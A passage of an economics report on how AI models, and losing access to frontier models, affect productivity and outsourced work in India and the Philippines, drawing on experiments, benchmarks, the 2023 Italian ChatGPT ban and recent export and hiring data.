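Merali (2025), a second paper titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, studied more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They revised reports, evaluated contracts, analysed test results and made slides, taking about 26 minutes per task. Again, some worked without AI and the rest used one of 13 models. A better model helped less than it had in the first paper.

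| Effect of ten times the training compute | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 12.3% less | About 6% less, but could be chance |
| Quality of the person's work with AI (out of 7) | 0.25 points higher | No change |
| Earnings per minute, with bonuses | 16% higher | About 10% higher, but could be chance |
| Quality of the AI's work alone (out of 7) | Not reported | 0.51 points higher |

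The estimate for time in the second experiment is very imprecise. Given its standard error, the effect of a tenfold increase in compute could have been anything from a 16% cut in time to a 6% increase.

On tasks that needed only analysis and writing, people without AI averaged 3.52 points for quality, while people with AI averaged about 4.35, whichever model they had. The strongest models working alone scored above 6. People improved the weak models' drafts but made the strong models' drafts worse.

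Merali concludes that human users limit the gains from the best models. If so, losing access to those models would do little harm to an office whose staff use AI for help and rewrite its output, but more to one that sends out the model's work unchanged. Translators may fall between the two because they can often keep most of a good draft, which might explain why better models improved their grades.

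### What a few months' lag would cost

Release date is a better measure than training compute of how far behind a firm's models are, since Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with far less compute. In Merali's second experiment, which also compares models by release date, each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%.

At that rate, a model four months old saves about 3% less time than a new one, and a model eight months old saves about 5% less. In the claims example, if Ohio had the newest model and Manila had one eight months older, Ohio's cost per claim would fall from $3.00 to about $2.84, while Manila's would still be 75 cents.

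Even 8% may be too high, because Merali treated people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The figure therefore mixes the benefit of having any AI with the benefit of having a newer one. Merali's headline figure for the benefit of any AI, an 81% rise in base earnings per minute, is also generous. The paper's unadjusted averages are $0.98 without AI and $1.47 with it, a gain of 50%. AI users finished only about 6% sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance, so a minority who worked very fast probably account for much of the gain in earnings.

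Both experiments could also understate the value of a new model in 2026, because they used short tasks and ordinary chatbots with few or no tools, not agents. AI raised earnings by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing, but by only 34 cents a minute on tasks that needed several steps in other software, such as making a Gantt chart and emailing it. An agent with access to that software would probably do better. Merali's registered plan for the wider study also included software engineers and solicitors, whose work AI might affect differently.

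Any office can afford chat assistance. The AI use of all 300 translators cost less than a dollar in total. An agent that costs $40 for a full day's work, as in the earlier example, would have to raise a Manila worker's output by 83% to pay for itself. The raw average speed gains in both of Merali's experiments were smaller than that.

### Tests of whole tasks

OpenAI's test GDPval measures the quality of a model's unedited work. Its tasks come from professionals in 44 occupations with an average of 14 years' experience (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). The tasks ask for the documents, spreadsheets and presentations these professionals produce at work. Another expert in the field compares the model's version with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie (Epoch AI describes the procedure).

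In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47% of the comparisons, and GPT-5 won or tied 38.8%, according to CoinGeek, a trade publication. OpenAI's later update put the best model at about 74%. Artificial Analysis runs its own version and ranks models by Elo rating. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. If the ratings work as they do in chess, Kimi would win about 49 of every 100 direct comparisons with Claude. A Manila firm that lost access to American models and switched to Kimi would do almost as well on these tasks.

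AI looks much less capable in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which gave AI agents real freelance projects such as product designs, floor plans, animated advertisements, data analysis and web apps. The 240 projects came from freelancers on Upwork (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). The typical project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it.

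The best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. By July 2026, Fable 5 passed on 15.8%, Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Developers have released newer models since, so the best rate is probably higher now. The government's June order restricting access interrupted the test when evaluators had scored Fable 5 on only 218 projects, The Decoder reported, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the others.

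These scores suggest that customers whom that order forced back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 could no longer complete about 18 of the 240 projects, nearly half of those that Fable 5 could do. That loss is far larger than the few per cent of working time in Merali's experiment, but part of it comes from higher spending on Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. If every attempt had used its whole budget, each accepted project would have cost about $950 with Fable 5 and $600 with Opus 4.8. Most attempts stayed under the limit, so the real costs were lower, but Fable 5 may still have cost more per accepted project.

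The leaderboard has no score for Kimi or any other leading open-weight model, so it can't show how far these models lag on freelance work. But its results cast doubt on using time horizons to estimate that lag, because agents' success did not fall as projects got longer. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. The same lag in months might therefore mean a very different loss of work for a freelance designer than for a programmer.

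### Why the two tests disagree

The two tests differ most in their instructions. GDPval's tasks come with detailed specifications, while the freelance projects use the vaguer briefs that real clients write, as Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* points out. Offshoring has long favoured work that a buyer can specify in advance, so GDPval may be the better guide to what a large outsourcing office does. The freelance projects are closer to what small firms and individuals abroad sell online.

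Neither test shows whether AI can do a whole job. The Remote Labor Index excludes work that involves talking to clients, such as customer service, which is the Philippines' best-known export. Epoch AI reviewed the tests in February 2026 and considered their tasks too self-contained to indicate full automation. It later tried six models on eleven tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that the models could "not yet" automate its work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

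Human judges also matter because AI judges can overrate work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models, but it then rated GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human judges. One reason was that GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make a good picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model behind it was crude. An insurer that relied on AI to check an agent's work could make the same mistake.

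A third set of tests suggests that better models bring small improvements across most work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of AI's work on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They found little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. If that is right, a country with last year's models would be somewhat worse at most written work but would rarely be shut out of a whole occupation. The tasks were all ones that a language model could attempt, so the results are weaker evidence about design or engineering, where Fable 5 doubled the previous score.

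### When AI slowed people down

Some experiments found no gain. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software projects they knew well. They took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet believed it had sped them up, so people's own impressions of AI's value are weak evidence.

METR repeated the trial from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to help. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with it and the 47 new ones took 4% less, but chance could explain either result (METR, 2026).

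METR considers even these figures unreliable because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do unaided, and one never finished a task without AI. Because these choices left out the programmers and tasks with the most to gain, METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger than it measured. Respondents to a later METR survey estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, gave the lowest answers.

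For unequal access, the change between the two trials may matter more than either result. AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers, while those from late 2025 probably sped them up. If so, being several months behind could once have meant losing the whole benefit for this kind of work. As models improve, the same lag may only reduce the benefit, because the older model already helps.

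### Who gains most

In the translation experiment, Merali split people by how long they had taken on the first, unaided text. A tenfold increase in compute cut the slower half's time by 21.1% and the faster half's by 4.9%. If a fast translator takes 8 minutes on a text and a slow one takes 12, the better model would cut their times to about 7.6 and 9.5 minutes, so the slow one would take about 24% longer instead of 50%.

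If workers in an offshoring country have less experience than their competitors, AI's larger gains for less experienced workers narrow the gap between the two countries. Clients then give up less quality to pay lower wages, which favours offshoring as long as both countries can buy the same models. Losing access to those models would hurt the less experienced workers most and reopen the gap. However, these studies compare people within one occupation, and an office in Manila that has handled American claims for ten years may be more skilled than a new team in Ohio.

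The same effect could bring work back. A contract stays in Manila partly because a new office elsewhere would need years to match the experienced staff there. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, explains that the support study's data are consistent with the AI passing on the best agents' methods to everyone else. If an insurer can teach new clerks this way, it can move the work more easily, and the methods those clerks learn may have come from Manila's best staff.

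AI doesn't always help weaker workers. *Generative AI in Action* found signs that it can disrupt how top performers work, which would narrow the gap by lowering their performance. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on WhatsApp. On average the adviser made no difference to their results. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained from the advice and those who were struggling did worse, so the gap widened. A support agent answers similar questions all day and quickly sees whether an answer worked, while a shop owner has to judge whether the advice suits the shop. Processing routine claims is closer to the agent's job.

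Agents that finish whole tasks affect the worker in Manila differently. When AI only assists a person, the client still has to hire someone, and the cheapest competent person may live abroad. When an agent does the whole project, the client pays mostly for tokens, which cost the same everywhere. Fable 5 could replace the freelancer on about one in six projects in the Remote Labor Index. Someone still has to check which projects it did well enough, and that person could be in either country. Merali found that people made the best models' work worse, so employers may eventually drop some of the checkers too. They will probably keep checkers longer for insurance claims, where the checker's main job is to catch rare, expensive mistakes that barely affect an average grade.

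### From tasks to firms

A large gain on one task can be a small gain for the firm. Suppose a clerk spends 30% of the day reading claim forms and a model halves the reading time. The day's work then takes 85% as long, so output rises by about 18%. A perfect model that read every form instantly would raise output by 43%, because the clerk would still have to do the other 70% of the work, such as phoning customers and checking records. Moving from the good model to the perfect one would therefore add at most 25 percentage points to the office's output gain until it reorganises the rest of the job.

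The other steps can also get slower. Faros AI, which tracks how software teams work, followed 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 the developers were still getting more done individually, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026). A supplier paid for working software, as many Indian companies are, has to pay for the extra review and repair.

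Company accounts show even less gain. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) reported in October that Apollo, an investment firm, had found flat profit margins and flat inflation-adjusted revenue per worker at 493 large companies outside the seven largest technology firms. Flat margins alone would not prove that AI has no effect, because competition can force firms to pass savings on to customers. National statistics are a little more encouraging. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas at first found no sign in them of the gains seen in experiments, but changed this view in March 2026 after a large upward revision of the data.

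The effect on jobs also depends on demand. If the 1,000 clerks in a claims office each process 14% more claims per hour, but clients send no more claims than before, the office needs only about 877 clerks.

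## What happened when access was cut off?

The experiments comparing better and worse models lasted minutes or hours and involved volunteers, whereas a real cut-off affects a whole country at once. The best-studied case is Italy's in 2023. On 31 March, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI shut out users there for four weeks.

Two teams of economists studied the ban's effect on programmers. Both used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because its public record shows who changed what and when. They compared programmers in Italy with those in nearby countries that kept ChatGPT. The comparison is fair only if activity in Italy and those countries had moved together before the ban.

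### Italian programmers without ChatGPT

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked how often about 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France released a finished version of a program. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, releases fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. The absolute drop was small, at 1.2 percentage points, because only about 2.4% of these users released anything on a typical day. Three broader measures of activity showed no clear change.

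A year later, a second version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), replaced this paper. It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and found no overall change in Italian output over the first four working days. Less experienced programmers, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to do some work on GitHub in the first two of those days. Project owners also accepted more of these programmers' proposed changes. Experienced programmers resolved fewer reported problems, but that result is weaker.

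Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been slowing beginners down because they couldn't spot its mistakes. They cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions contained errors, and readers missed those errors 39% of the time.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found the opposite for beginners. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it, and measured output by counting new projects, code changes and proposed changes. Italian output fell by 6.4% during the ban, with a plausible range of about 2% to 10%, and returned to its earlier level once ChatGPT came back. Output from the newest quarter of users fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban, while more experienced users showed no clear change. Italians also took up 8.4% fewer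 new programming languages during the ban, but that drop could more easily be due to chance.

Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to see the effect on software, which people build in cycles of design, coding and testing. That can't be the whole explanation, because their own estimate barely changed when they used only the first week of the ban. The teams also used different comparison countries and defined beginners differently. The effect on an average programmer's output was probably between zero and a tenth. Neither team could see private code, where companies keep much of their commercial work.

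### Countries that never had ChatGPT

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in some countries, which allows a comparison over a longer period. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development Activity* (Quispe and Grijalba, 2024) compares 120 countries that had ChatGPT with 27 that didn't, using GitHub's quarterly totals from 2020 to early 2023. Across three statistical methods, the estimated increase from ChatGPT's availability ranged from 595 to 899 code uploads per 100,000 people each quarter, compared with an average of 742 before.

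Using their simplest method, Quispe and Grijalba estimate that ChatGPT added 579 developers per 100,000 people. That would mean an increase of at least 80% within four months of its release, which is not believable next to the 6.4% that Italians lost without it. Richer countries have more programmers per person, so their totals grow faster in absolute terms for many reasons. Some countries without ChatGPT, such as Iran and Russia, were also under heavy sanctions. When Quispe and Grijalba weight the 27 countries without ChatGPT so that their combined past trend resembles that of the other 120, the estimate falls to 14 or 52, neither distinguishable from zero.

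Scientists in restricted countries seem to have used ChatGPT anyway. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, trained a program to recognise text that ChatGPT had polished, partly from words it overused, such as "delve". They ran it on abstracts from about 340,000 scientific papers. By August 2023, the share flagged had reached 22% for China, where both OpenAI and the Chinese government restricted ChatGPT, and 11% for countries with access. In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, when it had no major rival, the share did not clearly differ between countries with and without access.

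Chinese scientists may have had more use for a tool that improves their English, and might have used it even more without restrictions. Bao and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still slightly higher in the restricted ones. But more than 80% of the papers from restricted countries came from China, so this is mostly a comparison of China with its neighbours. Polishing an abstract also takes only one or two requests, which a scientist can send from a borrowed account, whereas an agent that processes claims all day needs a steady, paid connection.

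Evidence on programmers suggests the opposite. Quispe and Grijalba describe a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that after ChatGPT's release, posts on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, fell relative to posts on similar Russian and Chinese sites. If programmers in Russia and China had adopted ChatGPT as freely as those elsewhere, posts on their sites should have fallen just as fast.

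### Ways round a ban

Many Italians looked for a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that the ban raised Google's index of interest in VPNs, which runs from 0 to 100, by 52 points in Italy on the first working day. The effect faded over the next three days. Use of Tor bridges, which are hard-to-detect entry points to a network that hides a user's location, was about 9% higher over the week. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky attributed the brief drop in releases to the time people spent finding a way back to ChatGPT.

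These figures weaken one check by Bonabi and colleagues, who looked at the first week of the ban separately because they assumed few people would have a VPN by then. Italians were searching for VPNs that week. If many of them got one, losing ChatGPT completely would have reduced output by more than 6.4%.

Switching to another model was harder. Google's Bard did not reach Europe until July 2023, and GitHub Copilot was still available but cost money. Bonabi and colleagues found that output fell by 5.2% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in others. This is consistent with some people having switched to Copilot, but the difference is too small to rule out chance.

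In countries with permanent restrictions, a market has developed for ways around them. Bao and colleagues describe sellers of ready-made accounts, foreign phone numbers and access through intermediary servers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell frontier models at a discount to customers anywhere, and reports that some misstate which model they are selling. A company that buys access this way might pay for a frontier model and get a much weaker one.

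A large outsourcing company has less room to evade a ban than a scientist or a freelancer, because its clients audit it and it would risk losing a contract, not just an account. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks. In June 2026 Greenberg Traurig advised companies to record when they suspended Fable 5 and which model replaced it, and to check whether suppliers were still sending requests to Fable 5. If clients asked outsourcing companies for the same records, secret use would be easier to discover.

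Some employees break such rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% suspected or had evidence that staff used prohibited AI tools. A clerk in Manila could paste a claim into a banned chatbot on a phone, but connecting a banned agent to the insurer's records would require help from the company's IT department. A ban would therefore probably stop the most productive uses of AI first.

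### The June 2026 suspension

The suspension of Fable 5 can't show what unequal access does, because American customers lost access too. The model had also been on sale for only three days, too little time for most companies to build it into their work.

Indian suppliers still had reason to worry. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) had announced its partnership with Anthropic a day earlier, and Infosys and HCLTech also had agreements with frontier developers. Analysts quoted by Business Today (2026) expected no immediate disruption, because most of the projects were still pilots and large suppliers worked with several AI companies. TCS, for example, also had partnerships with OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Prashant Yadav of the consultancy Amrop India said that most current work with AI doesn't need the latest frontier model (*Anthropic pulling the plug will push Indian IT firms to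 adopt model-agnostic*, HFS Research, 2026, republished from the Indian news site Moneycontrol).

Companies with engineers in India and managers in the United States were more exposed in principle. Atomicwork has about 25 employees in the United States and most of its product engineers in Bengaluru. Its co-founder Vijay Rayapati said that any AI team with members who weren't US citizens was now at a competitive disadvantage (Singh 2026, *As Anthropic suspends access to new models, India debates its AI future*). This was not yet true, because teams made up entirely of US citizens had lost Fable 5 too, but it would become true under a similar order if developers could check nationality.

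Everest Group's *Why frontier AI model restrictions challenge global operating models* describes how this could affect a larger company. Its hypothetical example is a bank whose financial-crime teams in India, Poland and the Philippines all use the same AI tools. If one office lost access, the quality of its work would fall behind, staff would hand over more cases to other offices, and the bank would reallocate work "under pressure". Contract announcements would not show this shift, because the bank could make it without changing suppliers or signing a new contract. Everest advises companies on outsourcing, so it has a commercial interest in such problems.

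Within the United States, the order reportedly shut British- and Canadian-born researchers out of work on frontier models, according to UBS's *What tighter US frontier model rules could mean for the AI trade*. The Swiss bank doubted the restrictions would last.

Analysts mostly predicted changes to contracts and systems. Iti Choudary of Everest, speaking to Moneycontrol, predicted project delays, contract reviews and new risk assessments. Forrester's *Total Recall* advised companies to list every process that depends on a single model and to test a fallback before they need one. It warned that moving to a European or Chinese model would only replace one foreign dependence with another. Greenberg Traurig added that even a switch to Opus 4.8 might need a review first, because of promises to customers or rules about handling data. A supplier whose client has approved only one model could therefore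 have to wait for permission to use a substitute, even if it had one ready.

No client is known to have rewritten a contract because of the suspension, and no one appears to have measured its effect on output or sales. UBS reported that Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the tokens used by OpenRouter's ten most popular models in mid-June, up from under 1.2% in late 2024. But Chinese developers already had a majority by another measure in April, so the suspension can't explain most of that rise.

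### What a longer cut-off could cost

Italian programmers lost a chatbot that was four months old and often wrong, and many probably got it back through a VPN. A lasting cut-off now would affect people who rely much more on AI. The diary study *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) cites a 2024 Microsoft survey suggesting that three-quarters of knowledge workers already used AI at work. But Italians lost the only major general-purpose chatbot they had, while a country cut off from American models today could still use open-weight ones. According to TechRepublic's *India's Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (2026), open-weight models can replace American systems in many commercial uses, but India has fewer proven domestic alternatives for advanced coding and complex work by agents.

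The claims example shows why losing an agent could matter far more than losing a chatbot. In the first two rows of the table, the invented 75 cents is the cost with a chatbot, and the losses are those that Bonabi and colleagues measured. The last two rows use the earlier prices for an agent, which Ohio keeps.

| What Manila loses | Manila's cost per claim before | Manila's cost after | Ohio's cost |
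|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot, average staff | $0.75 | $0.80 | $3.00 |
| A chatbot, new staff | $0.75 | $0.88 | $3.00 |
| An agent, with no replacement | $0.30 | $0.75 | $0.70 |
| An agent, replaced by a weaker one that needs twice as much checking | $0.30 | $0.40 | $0.70 |

In this example, the work becomes cheaper in Ohio only if workers in Manila have no agent at all. If they have an open-weight agent, the work stays much cheaper in Manila, even if people have to spend twice as long checking the agent's output.

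A sudden cut-off would cause a more urgent problem than higher costs. With the agent, 133 people in Manila check the 8,000 claims an hour that 1,000 clerks used to process. Without it, those 133 people would process about 1,060 an hour by hand, or 13% of the usual number. The company could not rehire and train hundreds of clerks in a few days, and the insurer's customers would be waiting for their money. Whether the company kept the contract would depend largely on how quickly it could switch to another agent.

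## Is outsourced work already moving?

India and the Philippines have had ChatGPT and its successors on nearly the same terms as their clients, and neither has lost access for longer than the June suspension. Their recent figures are therefore better evidence about the effects of AI in general than about unequal access. Both countries' service exports have kept growing since 2022, but clients of the large Indian suppliers now demand lower prices, and the Philippine industry has cut its forecasts.

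### Exports and jobs since 2022

The most detailed Indian figures come from the central bank's annual survey of software exporters. For 2025–26 the bank contacted 7,569 companies, and the 2,363 that replied accounted for about 89% of estimated exports, according to Business Standard's *India's software services exports rise 8.2% to $221.4 bn in FY26* (2026). The Philippine figures come from IBPAP, the outsourcing industry's own association. Indian years in the table start in April.

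| Year | India, all software services | India, business process outsourcing only | Philippines, whole outsourcing industry | Philippines, jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $185.5 billion | $51.2 billion | $32.5 billion | 1.57 million |
| 2023 | $190.7 billion | $50.1 billion | $35.5 billion | 1.70 million |
| 2024 | $204.7 billion | $55.8 billion | $38.0 billion | 1.82 million |
| 2025 | $221.4 billion | $56.0 billion | $40.3 billion | 1.89 million |

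India's total grew by 19% over the three years, but call centres, bookkeeping and other business process outsourcing grew by only 9%, and hardly at all in the last year. These are among the jobs that AI can do most easily. However, growth was also erratic in the previous two years, with a 2% fall followed by an 11% rise, so one flat year is weak evidence of a trend.

India's exports of medical transcription and document management fell from $0.8 billion in 2023–24 to $0.1 billion in 2024–25, the Reserve Bank of India reported. AI is a plausible cause because speech recognition can turn a doctor's recording into text. But the bank gave no cause, and its category for "other" outsourcing grew by more than $5 billion in the same year, so some companies may have reported the work under a different heading.

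Other counts of India's exports for 2025–26 also show growth, but at different rates. The balance of payments, which records all of the country's foreign transactions, shows software exports rising 12.8% to $203.7 billion. In February, before the year ended, the industry association Nasscom estimated growth of 5.6%, to $246 billion, as Business Standard reported. The Dutch bank ING puts software exports at 5.2% of India's GDP, up from 3.3% before the pandemic (Business Standard's *India's outsourcing industry holds ground as AI reshapes jobs, says ING* (2026)).

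The Philippine outsourcing industry is still growing, though more slowly each year. Its workforce grew 8% in 2023, 7% in 2024 and 4% in 2025, and IBPAP, the industry association, forecasts less than 3% for 2026. But the country's share of the world's outsourcing jobs rose from 15% in 2022 to 17% in 2025, so the Philippines was not losing work to other countries overall.

IBPAP had planned for the industry to reach $59 billion in revenue and 2.5 million jobs by 2028, according to Knight Frank's *The offshoring sector in the Philippines enters a new era of growth* (2024). In July 2026 it lowered these targets to between $43.3 billion and $50.5 billion in revenue and between 1.85 million and 2.14 million jobs, citing the rapid adoption of AI and stronger foreign competition (BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026)). In the worst case,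 the industry would employ about 90,000 fewer people in 2028 than IBPAP expects for 2026, while earning slightly more.

### Capability centres take a larger share

The companies that built India's software industry are getting less of its growth. The ten largest listed suppliers increased their combined revenue by only 3.6% in 2025–26, to $93.3 billion, according to Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026). That equals 45.8% of India's software exports, down from a peak of 71.9% in 2017–18. Even this overstates their share, because their revenue includes sales in India and work done by their foreign offices. Their Indian parent companies earned $67.3 billion in foreign currency, a third of the country's software exports.

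Business Standard suggests that global capability centres have taken much of the rest. The central bank's survey offers some indirect support. Multinationals usually set up their Indian subsidiaries as private limited companies, while the largest Indian suppliers are public limited companies. Between 2022–23 and 2025–26, exports grew by about 29% for private limited companies and about 6% for public limited companies. The private group also includes many small Indian suppliers, so not all of its growth came from capability centres.

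When an American bank moves work from an Indian supplier to its own office in Hyderabad, India's exports and employment may hardly change. The bank keeps the profit margin it used to pay the supplier, and Indian engineers may do the same work for a new employer. Such offices, known as capability centres, usually bill their parent companies for their costs plus a modest mark-up, so the exports they record mostly cover local wages and rent.

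The Philippines has fewer centres, about 160 according to Woman.ph's *IT-BPM Exec Optimistic Of Sector's Growth Amid Challenges*. Jack Madrid, the head of IBPAP, expects them to grow faster than the rest of the industry and bring in more revenue per worker.

### Who the largest suppliers are hiring

India's five largest IT suppliers added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 a year earlier (Business Standard, *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak*, 2026). The comparison overstates the improvement because TCS was cutting jobs in the earlier period, nearly 20,000 in all. The five companies employ more than a million people, so their combined workforce grew by less than 2%. Gaurav Vasu of the research firm UnearthInsight expects them to add fewer than 40,000 over the full year, which he considers the lowest in a decade.

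The staffing company Xpheno found that headcount at major Indian IT companies fell by 3% in 2026, according to the newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). Nasscom, however, estimated that the industry added 135,000 people in 2025–26, a rise of 2.3%. Part of the difference may be that Xpheno's figure covers IT and engineering staff, while Nasscom's covers the whole industry, including capability centres.

The mix of jobs has changed more than the total. About 60–65% of the net additions at the five largest companies were new graduates. Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that companies were laying off people with five to twelve years' experience in software maintenance, manual testing and technical support, where AI does more of the routine work. Hiring for AI, cloud, security and specialised engineering roles was growing by about 16% a year, while overall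 IT hiring had fallen by 3%. Someone who has tested software by hand for ten years may not qualify for the new jobs, so many people can lose their jobs even when the total is stable.

### The same work for less money

The clearest effect of AI is on prices. Sandeep Kalra, the chief executive of Persistent Systems, told Reuters that clients wanted the same work done faster and for 25% to 30% less. *AI reshapes India’s IT services sector contracts* (Ishwarbharath B, Abhirami G and Suresh, 2026) also describes new kinds of contract. In June 2025 HCLTech agreed to manage cloud computing for the German utility E.ON for free in the first year, with later payments tied to efficiency gains and business results. In February 2026 Cognizant agreed to share the savings from AI with Daimler Truck. Both accounts come from unnamed people familiar with the deals.

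Some clients now renegotiate outsourcing contracts before they expire, seeking either a discount or more work for the same fee. Sridhar Mantha, a supplier's AI chief, told Dhruvaraj (2026), in *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle*, that "AI moves in months; contracts move in years." If a supplier bills by the hour and AI lets three engineers do the work of five, the bill falls by 40% at once. Under a fixed fee, the supplier keeps the saving until the client notices. The research firm Gartner said such renegotiations were becoming more common but were not yet widespread, and that most involved large companies able to measure what AI had saved.

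A supplier can earn as much as before, do more work and still need fewer people. Suppose a client pays $100,000 a month for five engineers to maintain ten programs. With AI, three engineers are enough, and the client negotiates the price down by 28%, to $72,000. The client spends the saving on maintenance for four more programs at the new rate. The supplier's revenue is back to about $101,000 and it maintains 40% more programs, but it needs only about four engineers. Offshoring would look almost unchanged if measured by export revenue, higher if measured by programs and lower if measured by jobs.

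Clients gain most from a deal like this, but suppliers have not obviously lost. TCS kept its operating margin at 24% in the quarter to September 2026, and Infosys kept its at 21% (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *India’s IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*). TCS's chief executive, K Krithivasan, told Reuters that new work had so far made up for lower prices. The people who lose are mainly those the suppliers no longer need to hire.

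New AI work may partly replace older work. Nasscom put AI revenue at $10–12 billion in 2025–26, under 4% of the industry's $315 billion (Nasscom's *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026)). TCS reported AI revenue at an annual rate of $3.1 billion in the latest quarter, while its total revenue grew by only 0.5% from the quarter before. Suppliers define AI revenue differently (EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026)). Business Today's *AI revenue is surging at Indian IT firms* (2026) questions whether AI revenue represents new demand, since a company that automates a client's testing may gain an AI contract and lose the old testing one.

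Some contracts have moved between Indian companies. Mid-sized suppliers have grown much faster than the largest ones, because a large workforce is now less of an advantage in winning contracts. From April to June 2026, revenue rose by 16% at Persistent and by a third at Coforge, compared with 1% to 3% at the four largest Indian suppliers.

Industry executives also told Reuters that they were losing some work entirely, as clients used AI to do it in-house. This is the closest thing in the record to reshoring because of AI, but the executives named no clients and gave no amounts. The work also may not have returned to the clients' home countries, since a client could do it in-house at its own capability centre in Bengaluru.

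### What happened to freelancers

Online freelance platforms can show the effects of AI sooner than outsourcing contracts, because clients buy small jobs one at a time, with no long agreement to renegotiate. Several studies treat the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a natural experiment. They compare jobs it could do against jobs it could not, before and after that date.

*AI and Jobs* (2023) compared freelance translators with freelancers who did construction design. After ChatGPT appeared, translators took on fewer translation jobs, and their earnings from those jobs were 29.7% lower than the comparison with designers would predict. The estimate covers only translation jobs, so translators' total income may have fallen by less if some found other work.

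*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of job posts on a leading platform. Demand fell by 30% for writing, 21% for software and web development, and 10% for engineering, relative to work that depends more on manual skills. Demand for graphic design and 3D modelling also fell by double-digit percentages after the release of image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion.

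The review also includes much smaller effects. In one analysis, freelancers in writing-related occupations exposed to AI got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less. Job posts can fall more than each remaining freelancer's work if some freelancers leave the platform. In another analysis, web developers completed more tasks and earned more after ChatGPT's release, even though software job posts fell in the study above. The results depend on the platform, the period and whether the researchers count job posts, jobs or income.

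*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) measured each freelancer's exposure by the share of their bids that went to the kinds of work ChatGPT affected, so a person who sent eight of ten bids to such work would score 0.8. The study also followed freelancers who moved towards programming after ChatGPT's release. The estimated losses shrank when the study included people who had earned nothing before the release, mostly because they had no income to lose.

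All these figures combine freelancers from different countries, so they don't show whether the lost work had been offshored. If an American client replaces a translator in Manila with ChatGPT, the work has in effect returned to the United States, although nobody there has a new job. If the translator lived in Ohio, no work has moved between countries. A study that separated the two cases could measure reshoring directly. It could also test for an effect of unequal access by comparing freelancers in countries that had ChatGPT with similar freelancers in countries that did not, though it would have to account for the sanctions on some of the countries without ChatGPT.

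### Other causes of the slowdown

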